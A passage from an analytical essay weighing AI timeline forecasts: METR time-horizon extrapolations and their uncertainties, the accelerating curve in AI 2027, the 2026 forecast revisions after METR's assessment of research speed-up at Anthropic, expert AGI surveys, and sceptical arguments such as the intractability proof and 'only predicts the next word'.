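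The same limit applies to their forecast. They randomly altered their data 10,000 times and recalculated the date each time, which gave a central estimate of mid-2029 and an 80% interval about two years wide. They warned that the interval left out future changes in the trend and differences between test tasks and real work, "which are responsible for the majority of our uncertainty". *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends the trend line to a working year of 2,000 hours, also with 10,000 resamplings, and cautions that its intervals don't cover uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks. Anyone who treats the spread of a model's results as the range of possible futures has reified the model.

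Even the forecast's starting point depends on the choice of curve. In March, METR tried alternatives to its usual S-shaped curve and found that reasonable ones cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Oddly, one test showed that if Claude Opus 4.6 had done better, succeeding at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to nine. Its few failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which lengthens the horizon, as also happened with GPT-5.6 Sol.

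METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more. *How to game the METR plot* objects that the best models of 2025 all had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The January version had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for five of them and estimated the rest. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) suggests that the apparent acceleration early in the year might be a statistical artifact.

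Exponential growth makes up for a wrong starting point fairly quickly. Decisions about what to count can move the date further.

| Change to the calculation | Extra doublings | Delay at 89 days each | Delay at 207 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a curve that makes the starting horizon 35% shorter | 0.6 | 2 months | 4 months |
| Start from 5 hours instead of 12 | 1.3 | 4 months | 9 months |
| Measure tasks by the time an insider needs | 2.3 to 4.2 | 7 to 12 months | 16 to 28 months |
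| Aim for a working year instead of a working month | 3.6 | 10 months | 24 months |

The figures for insiders come from a test on METR's own software, in which outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the people who maintained the code.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) says the trend line is clear enough to suggest that METR is "measuring something real". That seems right, but real quantities can stop growing. A boy's height follows a smooth curve for years, but extending that curve would overestimate his adult height. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the statistical model behind the horizons doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't explain the exponential growth METR observed. They also see no reason why the present relation between human time and difficulty should hold for longer tasks. Going from 200 hours to 400 might take much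 more improvement than going from two to four, or much less.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The scenario *AI 2027*, from April 2025, relied partly on a steeper curve. Its authors gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then all the later ones together, however many there are, bring the total to

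4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The horizon becomes infinite in under four years.

In June 2025, a blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique of the forecast. titotal objected that on such a curve the ability of today's systems hardly affects the date. With the numbers above, a system with a one-hour horizon would reach a horizon of one working month in 24 months, while a system with a one-second horizon would take 39. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the second system would arrive 53 months after the first, not 15. titotal also argued that the curve fitted METR's past data badly and had not been justified.

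Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, acknowledged and corrected some errors but defended the accelerating curve. A machine that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. Kwa and colleagues also say that an AGI could technically have an infinite horizon. This is a sound reason to expect the curve to bend upwards at some point if AGI is coming, but it doesn't show when or how sharply, and the forecasters chose the 10% themselves. An infinite horizon isn't absurd, since it means only that success never falls below 50% as tasks get longer. But it would be a mistake to treat the date on which the formula reaches infinity as something found in the data.

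### How the forecasts moved in 2026

The AI Futures forecasters have changed their dates repeatedly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. New measurements explained part of the change, and Kokotajlo now thought horizons were doubling every 4 months, not every 5.5. But he had also lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months, from his forecast.

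Nobody has measured what horizon an automated coder needs. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other forecasting methods, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue.

The biggest change came in November, after METR staff had spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes their main estimate that, since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of Epoch AI's index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI was, by that guess, making progress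 about 1.7 times as fast.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that this put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They had been forecasting when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who also expects very fast progress, disagreed in *Quickly, There's No Time*, putting the chance at somewhat under 50%.

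This large change depends on a rather uncertain number. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. With the same 80% share, AI's own contribution would be a speed-up of 1.1 to 2.5. The calculation also compares slopes on an index whose spacing is a convention, so it has the weakness that Gregory Lewis found in claims about pace.

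METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check METR's reasoning. The assessment is good reason to think that research at Anthropic has sped up, but a much weaker reason to favor a forecast of 2027 over one of 2029.

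### Hours on a test and hours at work

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on time horizons with data from Google and OpenAI on how their own staff use AI. After allowing for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, Naam finds that the models had an 80% success rate on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's chart using Epoch AI's index gives time horizons 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google one.

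Some of the gap arises because the companies' staff know their own code. If insiders are 5 to 18 times as fast as METR's contractors, a factor of 33 shrinks to between two and seven. A constant gap would also only delay what the forecasts predict, by 20 months for a factor of 33 (five doublings at four months each). Naam accepts this in principle, but he finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. Four months is a short time, though, and staff who see a model handle easy jobs will probably start giving it harder ones, which would lower its success rate even as it improved. Still, these figures describe the work that AI is supposed to take over, for which the benchmarks are only a proxy.

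METR's November tests support the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A superhuman AI researcher would need this sort of judgement, and we can't predict when a machine will have it from a doubling time for tasks that a program can mark.

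Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, concludes that we learn "almost nothing" from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. This goes too far, because a reader who extended the chart in February would have had a fair idea of what September's models could do with a well-defined programming job, and many people earn their living from such jobs. But the chart can't be used to forecast all knowledge work.

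### Why 2027 and 2050 can both be serious forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026, and their median date for AGI was 2050. Skilled amateur forecasters said 2047. These dates are not directly comparable with AI Futures' 2027, because the experts gave theirs on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100. Their median estimate of the chance of that was 80%, and someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%.

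The institute's definition is also demanding, because AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A company could automate its AI research long before any machine was a better barrister, headteacher and psychotherapist than nine out of ten people in those jobs. AI Futures expects automated AI research to lead quickly to AGI in this sense, but that is a further claim that depends on feedback in AI research.

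The median also summarises widely differing answers, all given before METR published its findings about Anthropic. A sceptic who quotes 2050 as the experts' date without the conditions makes the same mistake that critics see in the METR chart.

### A proof that it can't be done

Some sceptics argue from a formal model of their own. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues try to prove that learning from data cannot produce human-level AI in a practical amount of time. They imagine an engineer who can get as many examples as she likes of what people do in different situations. She has to find a program within a set length limit that does what a person would do slightly more often than random guessing would.

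The proof is a reduction. It shows that a fast solution to one problem would give a fast solution to a second, which computer scientists believe has none. The second problem is to decide, from samples, whether some short program predicts the data perfectly or every such program does hardly better than chance. A fast learning method would solve it, because one could run the method and check whether the program it found predicted clearly better than chance. As far as anyone knows, the time needed to solve problems of this kind can grow very quickly as they get larger. If the time doubles with each extra item, a job that takes one second with ten items takes 36 million years with 60. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the AI systems companies can build in the near future are "at best decoys".

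The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. He pointed out that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the examples. It concerns a method that must cope with every distribution of situations and behaviour that a computer could generate, including ones with no pattern a learner could find. Human behaviour is one such distribution, and van Rooij and colleagues don't show that it is among the hard ones. To repair the proof, they would have to define "human-like" precisely and take account of the kinds of pattern real learning systems find easily.

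A problem that is explosively hard in the worst case can still be solved in practice. Finding the shortest route through a set of points is that hard, yet in 2006 researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip, because that layout wasn't the worst case. Language models already predict human writing far better than chance, which is hard to explain if developers face the theorem's formal problem. A defender could answer that the theorem is about how difficulty grows, and that the explosion comes with longer and more complicated behaviour. It might, but the theorem doesn't establish how long or complicated the behaviour would have to be.

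The argument therefore has the same flaw as a trend extended too far. Its conclusion depends on the model's requirement that learning work for any distribution, and nobody has shown that the real problem has this requirement. Guerzhoy's reply rebuts the impossibility proof, but it gives no reason to think that the data and computing power companies can afford will be enough.

### What "only predicts the next word" predicts

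The more common sceptical model is that an LLM "only predicts the next word". As a description of the output, this is nearly true. But the probability of any text can be written as a product of next-word probabilities:

P(*w*₁, *w*₂, …, *w*ₙ) = P(*w*₁) × P(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁)

Here P(*w*₂ | *w*₁) is the chance that the second word is *w*₂ if the first was *w*₁, and so on. The formula holds for every source of text, including a physicist writing a paper. A system that chose each word with the same probabilities as she does would write papers as good as hers. Producing text word by word therefore doesn't limit how good the text can be.

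Describing language models as text predictors has led to some successful predictions. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict text would do worse when the right answer was an unlikely string of words, even if the task had nothing to do with likelihood. They asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the message was a probable sentence and 13% when it was improbable. A person who knew the rule would have found both about equally easy.

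A sceptic can reasonably use the model to expect errors like these, but concluding from it that LLMs can't overtake people at research assumes that what the network learned in order to do its training task is as simple as the task itself. The description also leaves out later training, in which developers reward answers that pass a check, such as a program that runs or a proof that holds.

### The forecasters' records

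Both sides have made bad predictions. In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would be better at the job. Ten years later, software reads many kinds of scan well, but hospitals still employ radiologists.

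Recent forecasts have often underestimated AI progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a member of METR's staff, describes forecasts for 2026 that looked much too conservative about a month after they were made. The longest measured time horizon was then about five hours, and the trend up to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Astra seems to have reached twice that by September. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

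These are cases that people remember, not a fair sample. But the forecasts that predicted change too early were mostly about machines taking over whole jobs, while progress on test scores and well-defined tasks mostly came faster than forecast. We would expect this if trends are a good guide to the next few doublings of what they measure but a poor guide to when it will change the world. In one small example, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR estimated that the company's progress had only about doubled.

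*AI 2027* shows how much a forecaster's record depends on how it is measured. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues judged that events were five months ahead of the scenario because AI was speeding up research more than they had expected. That same month, Naam judged that the scenario had overestimated the length of task AI can handle in real research by a factor of more than 100. Both could be right. Lifland and colleagues' new forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 will be easier to judge because it has a date and a definition, but it makes an exception for a deliberate slowdown. Dario Amodei has called for such a slowdown, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI have supported him. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, the forecasters and their critics may still disagree about whether the model was wrong or the companies held back.
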